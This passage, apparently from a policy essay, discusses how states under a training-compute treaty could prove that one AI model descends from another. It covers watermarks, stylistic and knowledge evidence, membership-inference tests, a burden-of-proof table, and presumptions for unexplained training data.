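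A watermark in the text itself is more relevant to student models. It is a slight bias in a model's choice of words, which someone with the key can detect in a long enough passage. A student that trains on enough of this text may pick up the bias. Finding the bias in a student would show that it trained on watermarked text, but not whether its developer generated that text, bought it or collected it from public websites.

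Style is weaker evidence still. A model that uses another model's characteristic phrases, or gives the other model's name when asked what it is, may only have been trained on chatbot transcripts found online. Zhang and Goldstein cite research in which models of different origin gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts. Rare knowledge is stronger evidence. They mention that Llama3-V could read obscure ancient Chinese inscriptions that few developers would have had as training data, which helped connect it to another model, MiniCPM. But such knowledge alone can't distinguish copied weights from copied answers or a shared dataset.

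The most promising test for machine-written data examines the text itself. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents exact tests of whether a model or a piece of text is independent of a given model. The tests use the order in which the given model saw its training data, which leaves a faint trace in what the model memorizes. They require a lot of text or the retraining of several models, and the given model's producer must disclose at least part of the order, such as the sequence of its Wikipedia articles. An inspector with a whole training set has plenty of text, so the producer's cooperation is probably harder to get.

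### Burden of proof between distrustful states

The links differ so much in how well outsiders can prove them that a treaty shouldn't apply one standard to all of them.

| Link | Evidence without the developer's word | Presumption when records are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier weights or continued pretraining | Strong, if inspectors can test the weights | A high estimate of the ancestor's compute, or the whole cap if no estimate is possible |
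| Merging | Strong for the family, weak for individual parents | All of the developer's own earlier branches of the shared base count |
| Distillation from a teacher | Weak | A known teacher without a compute record used the whole cap |
| Training on another model's output | Weak from the finished model, better from the dataset | A large producer and a high rejection rate |

For inherited weights, the accusing state can reasonably carry the initial burden of proof, because a test can meet it. In the exact version of Zhu and colleagues' test, the p-value is valid however the accused developer trained its model, provided the accuser trained its own in the ordinary way. Both states should have registered hashes of their models beforehand, so that neither can build a matching model after the dispute begins. A match would then shift the burden to the accused developer, who would have to produce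 the missing entry or show another explanation, such as shared random starting weights.

Neither state is likely to hand its best model to the other for testing. Inspectors could run agreed software inside the developer's facility and take away only the result. The states could also exchange fingerprints, which for TrFP take up less than 0.3 megabytes per model. This protects secrets, but inspectors would still have to confirm that each fingerprint came from the model in use.

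An accuser would nearly always fail if it had to prove that one model descends from another through a teacher or training data. The developer can't prove the negative either, since no record demonstrates that a teacher never existed. But it can account for every dataset it trained on, so the treaty should require a complete account and presume the worst only about any missing parts. Suspicious outputs would justify inspecting the datasets but not finding a breach, because a test that is wrong in one accusation out of ten or twenty could then end the treaty over a lawful model.

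These presumptions are severe. Suppose a developer can't explain 1% of a 20-trillion-token training set, or 200 billion tokens. If the rule presumes that a model with 500 billion parameters generated them and that 99 of every 100 samples were discarded, generation comes to 2 × 5e11 × 2e13, or 2e25 FLOP. If the rule also counts half of that model's training compute, and presumes that its training used the whole 1e26 cap, that adds 5e25 FLOP, and the unexplained 1% uses up 70% of the developer's cap. Developers would have a strong reason to keep records, but the rule needs exceptions for ordinary web text with a documented download and for text that provably predates the cut-off date.

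Old models need separate treatment because nobody told their developers to keep such records. For models on the market before August 2025, the European Commission doesn't require providers to retrain when information about the training data is missing or would be disproportionately hard to recover, as long as they disclose and justify the gap. This allowance concerns duties to document and disclose, but a similar one under a cap could let existing models stay in use, while any further training would still be added to a high estimate of the compute already used.
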